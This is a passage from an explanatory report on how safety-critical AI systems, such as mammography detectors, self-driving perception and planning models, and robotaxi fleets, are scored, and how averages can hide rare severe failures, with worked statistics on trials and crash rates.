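If 30% of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's control group were visible at screening, a detector that caught all the visible ones would have prevented 28 interval cancers. A reduction in missed cancers therefore produces a much smaller proportional fall in the interval cancer rate, so a trial needs more women to detect it. To detect a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with 80% power, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had.

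A review led by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles found that AI systems tested on old mammograms flagged from 5% to 78% of interval cancers, depending on the study and the system (Green Prophet, *AI is finding cancer tumors faster*, 2026). These tests don't show whether a radiologist would have acted on the flags, and the reviewers wanted evidence from patients screened in real time.

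ScreenTrustMRI, another Swedish trial, made severity part of its main outcome. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute ran a risk model on the mammograms of 59,810 women whose screening had been clear, and it ranked 4,555 (7.6%) as high risk. They randomly assigned 1,315 of these high-risk women to ordinary screening or the offer of an MRI scan. Over 27 months they counted late detections, which, according to UA.News' *Sweden*, were interval cancers, invasive tumours over 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. The rate was 26 per 1,000 without MRI and 5 per 1,000 with it. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes this as more than a fivefold difference.

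So a trial with about one-eightieth of MASAI's participants found a much clearer effect on serious cancers, because the model had picked out women in whom such cancers were common. If the two groups were equal in size, the rates correspond to about 17 women in one and three in the other, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The trial measured what MRI adds for women whom the model ranks high, and did not compare detectors or thresholds.

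Women below the cut-off still had a low rate of late detections, just under three per 1,000, but there were about 55,000 women in this group. At these rates, and without MRI, about 160 late detections would occur among the women the model had ranked low and about 120 among those it had ranked high. Offering MRI to everyone above the cut-off would prevent most of the 120 but none of the 160. The clinic could lower the cut-off, but it would then need many more MRI scans for each cancer found.

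Neither trial can rule out a rare but serious kind of miss, such as an aggressive tumour type that the detector never recognises. MASAI used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, so it could also have missed a failure like the one on the Philips machines in the Swiss study. A larger British trial has started. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites will take part over three years, to test whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most mammograms. British women are screened every three years, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear and makes a difference easier to detect.

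### What the American regulator asks for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a detector may go on sale in the United States, published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. The draft recommended that makers report performance for relevant groups of patients as well as overall, with confidence intervals. Makers address the severity of errors in a separate risk analysis, which lists what could go wrong, how much harm it would do and what would prevent it. The draft did not recommend a score that weights errors by severity. FDA guidance does not bind makers, but a maker that ignores it has to justify its own approach.

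IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. In 2018 it became the first such system that the FDA allowed to give a result without a doctor interpreting the image. Its trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. For disease that was more than mild, the targets set in advance were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%, and the system achieved about 87% and 90%.

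The main targets graded severity crudely by leaving out mild disease, but they counted a patient close to losing their sight the same as one with moderate disease. A system could have met the sensitivity target while missing almost 15% of patients with moderate or worse disease, and the target did not separately limit how many of the missed patients could be the most urgent cases. A hospital that wants such a limit can ask the maker for the sensitivity at each stage of the disease and the number of patients used to calculate each figure.

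## Self-driving components: scoring perception, prediction and planning models

A pedestrian detector sends its output to other software, rather than to a doctor as a breast-cancer detector usually does, so the harm from its errors depends on what the car does next. Many self-driving cars have three learned parts. A perception model finds the vehicles, people and objects around the car, a prediction model estimates where they will move in the next few seconds, and a planning model chooses the car's path. In newer "end-to-end" designs, one network does all three jobs, turning camera images into a path. Each part has its own usual score, which can rank a more dangerous model above a safer one.

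### Average precision and the wrong misses

The usual score for a detector is average precision. Testers sort the objects the detector reports by its confidence in them and work down the list. At each step they calculate precision, the share of reports so far that are real objects, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. If the detector makes no false reports, average precision equals the share of real objects it finds. Testers calculate the score for each class of object and take the mean.

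Suppose a test contains 1,000 pedestrians and 1,000 cars. Detector A misses 20 pedestrians just in front of the self-driving car, and detector B misses 100 parked cars far down the road. Neither detects anything that isn't there. A has the higher mean average precision, 0.99 against 0.95, although a car relying on A would hit pedestrians and B's misses would hardly affect the drive.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by how much its errors change the car's plan. They trained a planning network on 1.2 million recorded trajectories from nuScenes, a public collection of short drives in Boston and Singapore. The network gives a probability for each place the car might be over the next four seconds. Testers run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's, and compare the results:

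PKL = sum over moments and places of P × ln(P/Q)

P is the planner's probability given the true objects and Q is its probability given the detected ones, so a perfect detector has a PKL of zero. As a simplified example, suppose the planner has two options at a single moment, braking or driving on. If a pedestrian is ahead, it brakes with a probability of 95%. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the probability of braking falls to 5%, PKL is 2.65. If missing a distant parked car lowers that probability only from 95% to 94%, PKL is about 0.001.

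Philion and colleagues tested this by deleting five vehicles from each nuScenes scene. The official nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in position and orientation, stayed about the same whichever vehicles they deleted, but PKL got worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast. They also showed online workers 75 scenes, each with two sets of artificial errors that the two scores ranked differently. In 79% of 730 responses, workers chose the set with the worse PKL score as more dangerous, though some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task.

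PKL can therefore reverse the ranking of two sets of errors. The study included only one real detector, so it doesn't show whether PKL would change the ranking of real detectors.

PKL also measures how much the plan changes, without accounting for how harmful the change is. If the road is clear and the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the probability of braking may rise from 5% to 95%. PKL is again 2.65, although needless braking is usually much less serious than hitting somebody. The score also depends on the planner, and *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns against comparing scores that come from different planners. If a planner doesn't react to people at the kerb, failing to detect them won't raise PKL, even when the miss is dangerous. Philion and colleagues average PKL over all scenes, so a rare dangerous miss can have little effect on the average when there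 are thousands of harmless ones.

### Displacement error

Testers usually score predicted motion by displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions. Suppose 100 people are waiting at a kerb and two step into the road. A model that predicts that everyone will wait is exactly right for 98 people and wrong by, say, 5 m for the other two, so its mean error is 0.1 m. A model that predicts both crossings but is always wrong by 0.2 m has twice the mean error, but only the second model would let the car brake in time.

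Planning models have the same problem when testers compare their paths with a human driver's. If the driver passed a cyclist with 1 m to spare, a path 1 m nearer the cyclist has a smaller error than a path 1.5 m further away, but it hits the cyclist. A planner can even score well without camera images. According to the *NAVSIM* benchmark paper (2024), about 75% of nuScenes scenes are simple straight driving, and a network that received only the car's own motion matched the best displacement errors on nuScenes.

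The Shifts benchmark tests motion prediction in unfamiliar conditions. Models use five seconds of traffic to predict the next five. The test set adds rain, sleet and snow, and two cities absent from the training data, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv (*Forecasting the Past*, 2026). *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) uses a score that rewards both accurate predictions and uncertainty estimates that identify likely errors. Testers replace predictions with the correct answers, starting with the most uncertain, and plot the average error as more are replaced. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better.

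This measure can favor a model that makes rare large errors without warning, so it isn't a tail measure. Of the two earlier models that locate pedestrians, A makes rare 5 m errors and B has a constant error of 0.2 m. B's area is 0.100. A's is lower, and so better, in both of these cases: 0.050 if A is least certain about its 5 m errors, and 0.099 if it is most certain about them.

*3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge* (Tseng, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports a score of 8.637, with a form of log loss as the error. The score combines accuracy with the quality of the model's uncertainty estimates, so it doesn't show how severe the worst predictions were.

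### Training a driving model on its worst tenth

*Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (Glassner, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to apply CVaR to driving. The team, at General Motors in Israel, trained a network to copy a rule-based driver in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The network predicted the car's path for the next 1.5 seconds from its speed and one camera image.

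Most of the training images showed a straight road, and after ordinary training the network did poorly on bends and near parked cars. The researchers therefore added one more pass through the data. In each batch, only the examples with the largest 10% of losses changed the network, which amounts to minimising CVaR for the worst 10%. They then let several versions drive on new tracks with parked cars in the way:

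| Version | Collisions per 100 miles |
|---|---|
| Network controls steering and speed directly | 183.3 |
| Network predicts a path | 12.7 |
| Network also learns to estimate its angle to the road and its distance from cars and lane markings | 0.83 |
| The same, with CVaR training | 0 |

Most of the improvement came before the CVaR step. The final version drove about 480 miles without a collision. At the previous version's rate, it would have had about four, and the chance of having none by luck would be about 2%, so CVaR training probably did help. By the rule of three, the final version's true collision rate could still be as high as 0.6 per 100 miles.

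However, the loss on easy examples was higher. Glassner and colleagues call this a "moderate decrease in performance" and show it as a curve, without giving a number. The loss measured how closely the network copied the simulated driver, not the harm its errors would cause. Following a straight road a little less exactly to avoid collisions reduces the expected harm, so even a developer with no aversion to risk would accept the trade. The simulator responded to the network's driving, but none of the other cars moved, so the result is little evidence of how the network would drive in traffic.

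### Composite driving scores

Newer benchmarks score a plan by its consequences. NAVSIM gives a planner real sensor recordings and asks for a path for the next four seconds. It then simulates the car on that path while everybody else repeats their recorded movements. The score for one scene is

score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

- NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
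- DAC is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- TTC is 1 if the car always keeps a minimum time away from a collision.
- EP is progress along the route, compared with what a rule-based planner achieves.
- C is comfort, based on acceleration and sudden changes in it.

Within a scene, no amount of progress or comfort can offset hitting a person, because the whole score is zero. But the benchmark then averages over scenes, and a planner can make up for a collision in one scene by going faster in others. Suppose two invented planners have perfect TTC and comfort:

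| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a collision | 2% | 0.5% |
| Progress in the other scenes | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Score in the other scenes | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Average score | 0.931 | 0.896 |

Planner A has the higher average score despite having four times as many collisions, and it would keep the higher score until it collided in 5.7% of scenes. Under this formula, one collision counts as much as losing 12 points of progress in each of 19 scenes. A developer who thinks a collision is worse than that should not choose a planner by this average score.

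Something similar has happened with real planners. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. In Bench2Drive, the planner drives 220 short routes in a simulator, where its actions change what happens next and other traffic reacts. These are five of their eight planners, with scores out of 100:

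| Planner | NAVSIM collisions (NC) | NAVSIM progress (EP) | NAVSIM overall | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive routes without an infraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70% |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42% |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 | 50% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 | 50% |

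On NAVSIM, DriveSuprim lost 1.4 points through collisions and SafeDrive lost 0.5, but DriveSuprim scored higher overall because it made more progress along the route. The test set has about 12,000 scenes, so if every collision involved another road user, DriveSuprim collided in roughly 170 scenes and SafeDrive in roughly 60.

The average of each subscore also doesn't show whether failures occur in the same scenes. A planner that collides in 2% of scenes and leaves the road in 2% scores zero in 2% of scenes if both failures always occur together, and in 4% if they never do. *S2Planner* (2026) therefore warns against calculating an overall score from published averages.

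Planners now come close to the human drivers' overall score of 94.8 on NAVSIM. The best version of DrivoR, in *Driving on Registers* (2026), scored 94.6. It made more progress than the humans (91.6 against 87.5) but had a lower collision subscore (99.1 against 100). The human score is inflated because the benchmark excludes every scene in which the human driver scored below 0.8, including any in which the human caused a collision.

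### When the car's actions change the scene

Across Wang and colleagues' eight planners, the overall NAVSIM score agreed well with the Bench2Drive driving score (rank correlation 0.90). Displacement error was a poor guide to the driving score. Their correlation among seven planners was −0.36, which was not statistically significant. Perfect agreement would be −1, because lower error is better.

SafeDrive is the main exception. It had the best collision subscore on the replayed recordings but completed only 42% of the simulated routes without an infraction. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful, because VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM and still did better in the simulator, and because most of the simulator results follow a protocol that scores speed separately. SafeDrive may instead have recovered poorly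 from its own small errors, which NAVSIM can't detect because each model submits only one plan.

Bench2Drive's driving score also measures more than safety. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and averages the results over routes. Some researchers use a stricter protocol in which each instance of driving too slowly also multiplies the score by 0.70. Under that protocol, a planner that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, while one that finishes with no infractions except driving too slowly twice scores 49. The collision subscore's weak correlation with this driving score (0.45) is therefore not evidence that collisions matter little.

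### Benchmarks built from rare scenes

An average over ordinary driving mostly reflects easy cases. On unselected recordings, a planner that keeps its speed and direction constant scores 79% on NAVSIM's measure, compared with 91% for human drivers. NAVSIM's filtered set excludes the easy scenes and those with a poor human score. On that set, the same planner scores 22% and human drivers score 95%.

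*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 4,021 clips for end-to-end driving from the robotaxi company Waymo. The dataset targets scenes that make up less than 0.03% of driving, including animals on the road, cyclists losing control and a scooter falling in front of the car. In a trial of the method for selecting these scenes, software picked out 6,888 miles from 6.4 million miles of driving, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what it found.

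Xu and colleagues argue that NAVSIM's formula works poorly for such scenes because it gives zero to a car that leaves the road, even when swerving partly off it is the safest way to avoid a crash. Waymo instead had people rate three possible paths for each scene. Raters start at 10 and deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when several faults coincide, but under the basic rule an unsafe path loses no more points than a path with two minor faults.

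A planner whose path stays close to a rated path gets that path's rating. At normal road speeds, it must be within 1 m sideways and 4 m lengthwise of the rated path after three seconds, with wider limits after five. Beyond those limits the score falls quickly, but never below 4. A planner that turns right where every rated path turns left gets 4, and so does one that hits a person. This floor limits how much a severe failure can lower the average. A planner that scores 8.2 on 95% of scenes and 4 on the other 5% averages 7.99, which is higher than the average of a planner that scores 7.9 on every scene.

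Among 19 entries, displacement error and the raters' score agreed only mildly. WayNet had one of the lowest displacement errors but a much worse rater score than most, and HMVLM showed the opposite pattern. Developers have also begun to train models to raise the rater score. Like CVaR training, this training emphasizes difficult cases. Poutine, fine-tuned to raise the rater score, scored 7.99, while AutoVLA, fine-tuned to lower displacement error, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of target, but the two models also had different training data.

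The Waymo benchmark uses recordings, so a planner never faces the results of its own mistakes. NAVSIM's second version partly tests how a planner handles them. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) first score a plan from the recorded position. They then start the car from about a dozen nearby positions, using artificial camera images made from the recording, and give most weight to the positions closest to where the first plan ended. They multiply the two stages' scores, so a collision with a road user in the first stage normally makes the result zero. Other vehicles react to the car by simple rules, but pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) places this version between a replayed recording and a full simulation like Bench2Drive.

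Rankings from the recorded and shifted positions mostly agree. For ten of the planners in the March 2026 results, the rank correlation between the two sets of collision subscores is about 0.8. But two planners, LTF and NavFormer, tied at 96.2 from the recorded positions and scored 77.7 and 85.7 from the shifted ones. A network given only the car's own motion scored higher than the constant-speed planner from the recorded positions (93.2 against 88.8) but lower from the shifted ones (77.2 against 83.2).

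In the second version of NAVSIM, better comfort and progress can still outweigh worse safety in the overall score. SimScale had better collision and road-keeping subscores than DrivoR in both stages, but a lower overall score (53.2 against 54.5). In the first stage, it made less progress than DrivoR, and one of its comfort subscores was 28.4, compared with DrivoR's 70.2. The 1.3-point gap in overall score is small. On the original NAVSIM, three training runs of a single planner differed by up to 1.1 points, from 83.3 to 84.4.

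Cao and colleagues compared their score with a full simulation for 83 planners. Their score accounted for about 80% of the variation in the simulation's scores, compared with 70% for the best earlier method based on recordings. They do not claim that it predicts how a planner will perform on real roads.

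## Self-driving fleets: crash rates and rare severe crashes

Robotaxis have now driven enough miles on American streets for researchers to compare their rates of ordinary crashes with those of human drivers, but fatal crashes are still too rare for such a comparison. A city deciding whether to admit a fleet can therefore know the fleet's average record fairly well but know little about its risk of fatal crashes.

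### Fewer crashes than human drivers

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published the most detailed independent comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles without a human driver and had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

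Robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whereas human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the reports on 736 robotaxi crashes from all companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. These judgements are subjective, but counting every "maybe" as a "yes" raised the robotaxis' crash rate.

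| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result is inconclusive because human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 crashes over the same distance. The gap may be smaller in San Francisco because the figure for human drivers covers a region that includes Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. Streetsblog SF (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also have contributed.

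Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate, based on 14 crashes. Part of that gap is because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had no occupants who could be injured. The study had too few crashes with pedestrians and cyclists to support a conclusion about either group. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69.

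None of the 64 crashes was fatal. However, human drivers would average only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes.

### Waymo's own figures by severity

Waymo's longer record covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas up to June 2026. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published rates and percentages.

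| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

All three severity levels have enough crashes to support a conclusion. Waymo had only three crashes that caused serious injury or death, but even there a rough 95% interval for the reduction runs from 85% to 99%. The company also reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 that human drivers would have had, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with 65.

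Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare its death rate alone with that of human drivers. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had been involved in two, the confidence interval for that count would reach 7.2, so chance could explain the difference. Waymo's much lower rate of serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely but doesn't prove it, since its ratio of injuries to deaths may differ from that of human drivers.

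The size of the reduction also depends on how Waymo estimates the human rate. For San Francisco, it uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure for the wider region is 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. If it applied the same allowance for unreported crashes to the regional figure, its reduction in San Francisco would be about 64% instead of 90%. The adjustment for busy districts is reasonable, but it accounts for much of the claimed benefit there.

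Waymo combines the miles of all its software versions, which can hide variation in the crash rate between periods of use. If a new version doubled the injury crash rate during its first ten million miles, the combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles. A regulator who wants to know whether the latest update is safe needs figures for that version, which will take time to accumulate.

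### Crashes a car causes and crashes it is only involved in

Most of these counts include every crash involving a robotaxi, whoever caused it. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in another five. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended the other vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, although that difference could be due to chance.

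American crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so if each crash has one main contributor, human drivers cause roughly 2.3 crashes per million miles. Waymo's five to ten crashes work out to 0.1 to 0.2 per million miles. The gap is large, but the researchers had to rely on the companies' own crash descriptions, many of which were partly redacted.

The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's 45 most serious crashes over several months to mid-2025. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off, which no driving model could have prevented. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo's cars were standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes the company reported in Los Angeles County in the first part of 2026.

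A developer comparing two versions of a driving system should look at the crashes each version causes. Suppose other drivers hit each version 54 times, while one version causes five crashes and the other causes ten. The totals are 59 and 64, a difference of 8%, although the second version causes twice as many crashes as the first. But a city also has a reason to count every crash, because a car that often brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind many times, and the other driver will usually get the blame.

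### Tesla's early record in Austin

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to intervene if necessary. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek listed nine crashes that Tesla reported to NHTSA from July to November, including collisions with a cyclist, an animal and an SUV in a construction zone. Electrek estimated from a chart in Tesla's earnings report that the robotaxis had driven about 500,000 miles, which gives a rate of 18 crashes per million miles.

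Nine is a small number, and chance could have made it higher or lower. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k crashes) = mᵏe^(−m) / k!

Here m is the number of crashes to expect over that distance. The 95% interval contains the values of m that would make nine neither surprisingly high nor surprisingly low, and it runs from 4.1 to 17.1. Jacobs (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, put the human rate at one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one per 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. That would be one to 2.5 crashes over Tesla's distance, so Tesla's drivers would seem clearly worse than people. The comparison has several faults, though:

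- A human driver might not have reported some of the nine. One was a collision with a fixed object in a parking lot, which the IIHS study would have excluded.
- The human figure counts crashes, while Tesla's counts its own vehicles in crashes. Since most crashes involve more than one vehicle, the matching national rate is about one per 300,000 miles.
- The national figure includes motorways, where people crash less often per mile than on city streets.
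- The distance is uncertain. Fortune (2026) gives about 700,000 paid miles up to November.

The IIHS study found that human drivers on Austin's ordinary streets had 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles, or about 1.7 per 500,000 miles. For the difference to be statistically significant, at least six of Tesla's nine crashes would have to be serious enough for a police report. If only 22% were, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla would have had two, about the same as human drivers. The true share was probably higher, because NHTSA had raised its reporting threshold just before Tesla's service began. The employees in the cars may also have prevented crashes that the software would have caused on its own. The record is a bad sign, but it doesn't show how much worse than a human driver the system was, if it was worse at all. It provides almost no evidence about severe crashes, because human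 drivers in Austin would have had only about a one-in-twelve chance of a serious injury crash over that distance.

Later reports leave the answer just as uncertain. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) counted five more crashes in December and January. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* summarised fuller descriptions of the crashes, which suggest that a person was driving the car remotely in at least two cases. Those two crashes provide little evidence about the software, though a passenger would be exposed to the same risk.

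In July 2026, Tesla claimed that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles with no employee in the car and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" meant any crash worth a police report, average human drivers in Austin would have a 27% chance of driving that far without one. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) found two incidents in the reports for mid-June to mid-July, both while the Tesla was stationary.

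In November, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) described eight crashes in the first two months of service of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. A critical commentary that month, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), argued that Tesla's robotaxi crashes were rising faster than its mileage. Whether eight crashes is a good or bad record depends on how far the Cybercabs drove and how serious the crashes were.

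### Severe failures despite a good average

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had claimed that its cars crashed far less often than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to make it safe after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

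Cruise's software caused the dragging, although Cruise didn't cause the first collision. An attentive person would have known somebody was under the car. A low crash rate over a million miles could not have ruled out this failure, because the failure depended on a rare sequence of events.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company took all its driverless cars off the road. NHTSA later penalised Cruise for failing to report the crash fully, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Teoh and colleagues say this crash and the 2018 Uber death in Tempe were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down whole programmes. Cruise's handling of the investigation also contributed to its closure, so public reaction to the crash does not fully explain it.

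Waymo has also had failures that led to recalls. In the United States, a recall may consist of a software update to every affected car.

- In 2025, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because faulty software made them hit chains, gates and other barriers, CBS News reports.
- In December 2025, it recalled its software again because cars had driven past stopped school buses.
- In 2026, it recalled almost 3,900 cars for driving into freeway construction zones, according to a headline in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

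Other robotaxi recalls have concerned flooded roads and smoke. These hazards hardly affect the crash rate, because a car can pass many stopped school buses before a child steps out, and floods are rare in the cities where Waymo has driven most. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways, where its cars have driven relatively few miles, so it would not include any crash in a freeway construction zone.

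A shared flaw puts the whole fleet at risk, but one update can also repair the whole fleet, whereas no single fix can correct a dangerous habit in thousands of human drivers. A recall is therefore evidence of both a failure and a working repair system, so the number of recalls alone is a poor measure of safety. It is more useful to know how long the flaw existed, how many people it put at risk, and whether it came back after the update.

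### How reliable is a human driver?

*Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that self-driving cars were slow to arrive because human drivers set a very high standard for reliability. Americans have about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal mistake in ten billion decisions. The essay compares this with a text-generating model that still failed about three times in 100,000 after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained it for reliability.

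The essay's estimate of one fatal error per 10 billion decisions assumes that drivers make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. Commenters objected that drivers instead make many small decisions and correct most of the bad ones in time. The objection is sound, because the figure of 100 is invented. With one critical decision per mile, the fatal error rate would be one in 100 million, a hundred times as high. Deaths per mile is a better standard for a fleet because it doesn't depend on this assumption.

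Others gave some of the credit to engineers, who have spent a century designing roads and vehicles around human mistakes. Machines make different mistakes, and the same roads may not protect people from them. For example, a driver who sees something strange ahead will usually slow down, but a self-driving car may not if its software confidently misidentifies the object.

The commenters also disagreed about which human drivers to compare self-driving cars with. One said a self-driving car should match a rested, attentive driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Another replied that the average is what matters if machines replace everybody. But a robotaxi first replaces a taxi driver, who is probably sober, unless low fares also attract people who would otherwise have driven home drunk. On an expected-harm view, the second commenter is right, and the correct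 baseline is whoever would otherwise have been driving.

Nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo compares its software with a model of such a driver in simulated conflicts, but says it can't turn the results into a crash rate per mile. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. Recent cars have better safety features, but the comparison with them can still include drunk drivers.

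Waymo's record on serious injuries compares well even with a much stricter baseline than the average driver. If careful drivers had a fifth as many serious crashes as average drivers, they would have had about 12 over the distance Waymo drove, while Waymo had three, and the difference would still be statistically significant. Waymo's advantage in overall crash rate is smaller. A careful driver with a third as many crashes as the average would do about as well as Waymo did in the IIHS study.

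### Early release and Koopman's objections

One standard for releasing a fleet is positive risk balance, which requires self-driving cars to do less total harm than the human drivers they replace. In 2017, a German government ethics commission made this a condition for allowing automated driving. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents American state safety offices, took a similar view after the IIHS study. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that people should judge the technology by data over millions of miles, not by a viral video or an isolated incident.

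Kalra and Groves (2017) argued for releasing self-driving cars early in *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report. They modelled many possible futures and compared releasing cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures over the first 15 years and in all of them over the longer term, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. Slightly safer cars begin saving lives at once, and driving on real roads helps developers improve them.

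Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that this assumes what a developer has to prove. Before release, nobody knows that a car is 10% safer than a human driver, least of all for deaths, because measuring a death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the cars cause 10% fewer deaths than human drivers and a 10% chance that they cause twice as many. The expected number of deaths is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.01 times the human number, so there is no expected benefit.

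Being able to withdraw the cars weakens this objection, as it did for the drug of uncertain safety, but the developer has to notice the danger in time and be willing to stop. Cruise, for example, stopped only after California suspended its permits.

Koopman also argues that lower total harm isn't enough, because it could hide a transfer of risk from passengers to pedestrians or children, and because an otherwise good record doesn't excuse a person who drives recklessly past a school bus. Waymo's figures partly address the concern about transferred risk, since its pedestrian injury crashes fell by 93%, more than its injury crashes overall, but they don't show whether children did as well as adults. Crash rates can't address the concern about recklessness, since it isn't really about the amount of harm.

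### No unreasonable risk, or a careful driver

Waymo's stated goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". To decide whether to release new software, the company divides the possible hazards into categories, sets a limit for each, and collects evidence that the software meets the limits. The evidence and the argument built on it are called a safety case. Waymo doesn't rely on positive risk balance for this decision, and it says that its crash statistics can't establish what is "safe enough". Teoh and colleagues likewise write that a crash rate below the human one does not make a fleet "safe".

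This standard can catch a hazard that has not yet hurt anybody, such as driving past stopped school buses. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which risks are unreasonable, and for Waymo's releases that is mainly Waymo. The standard can also lead to more deaths than it prevents if a regulator ignores the risk of people driving instead. On Waymo's figures, people have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. Suspending the whole fleet over one flaw is worthwhile only if the flaw would do more harm before the company repairs it than the additional crashes would. If a company can restrict its cars, for example by keeping them off freeways until an update is ready, the regulator often doesn't have to choose between suspending the fleet and accepting the hazard.

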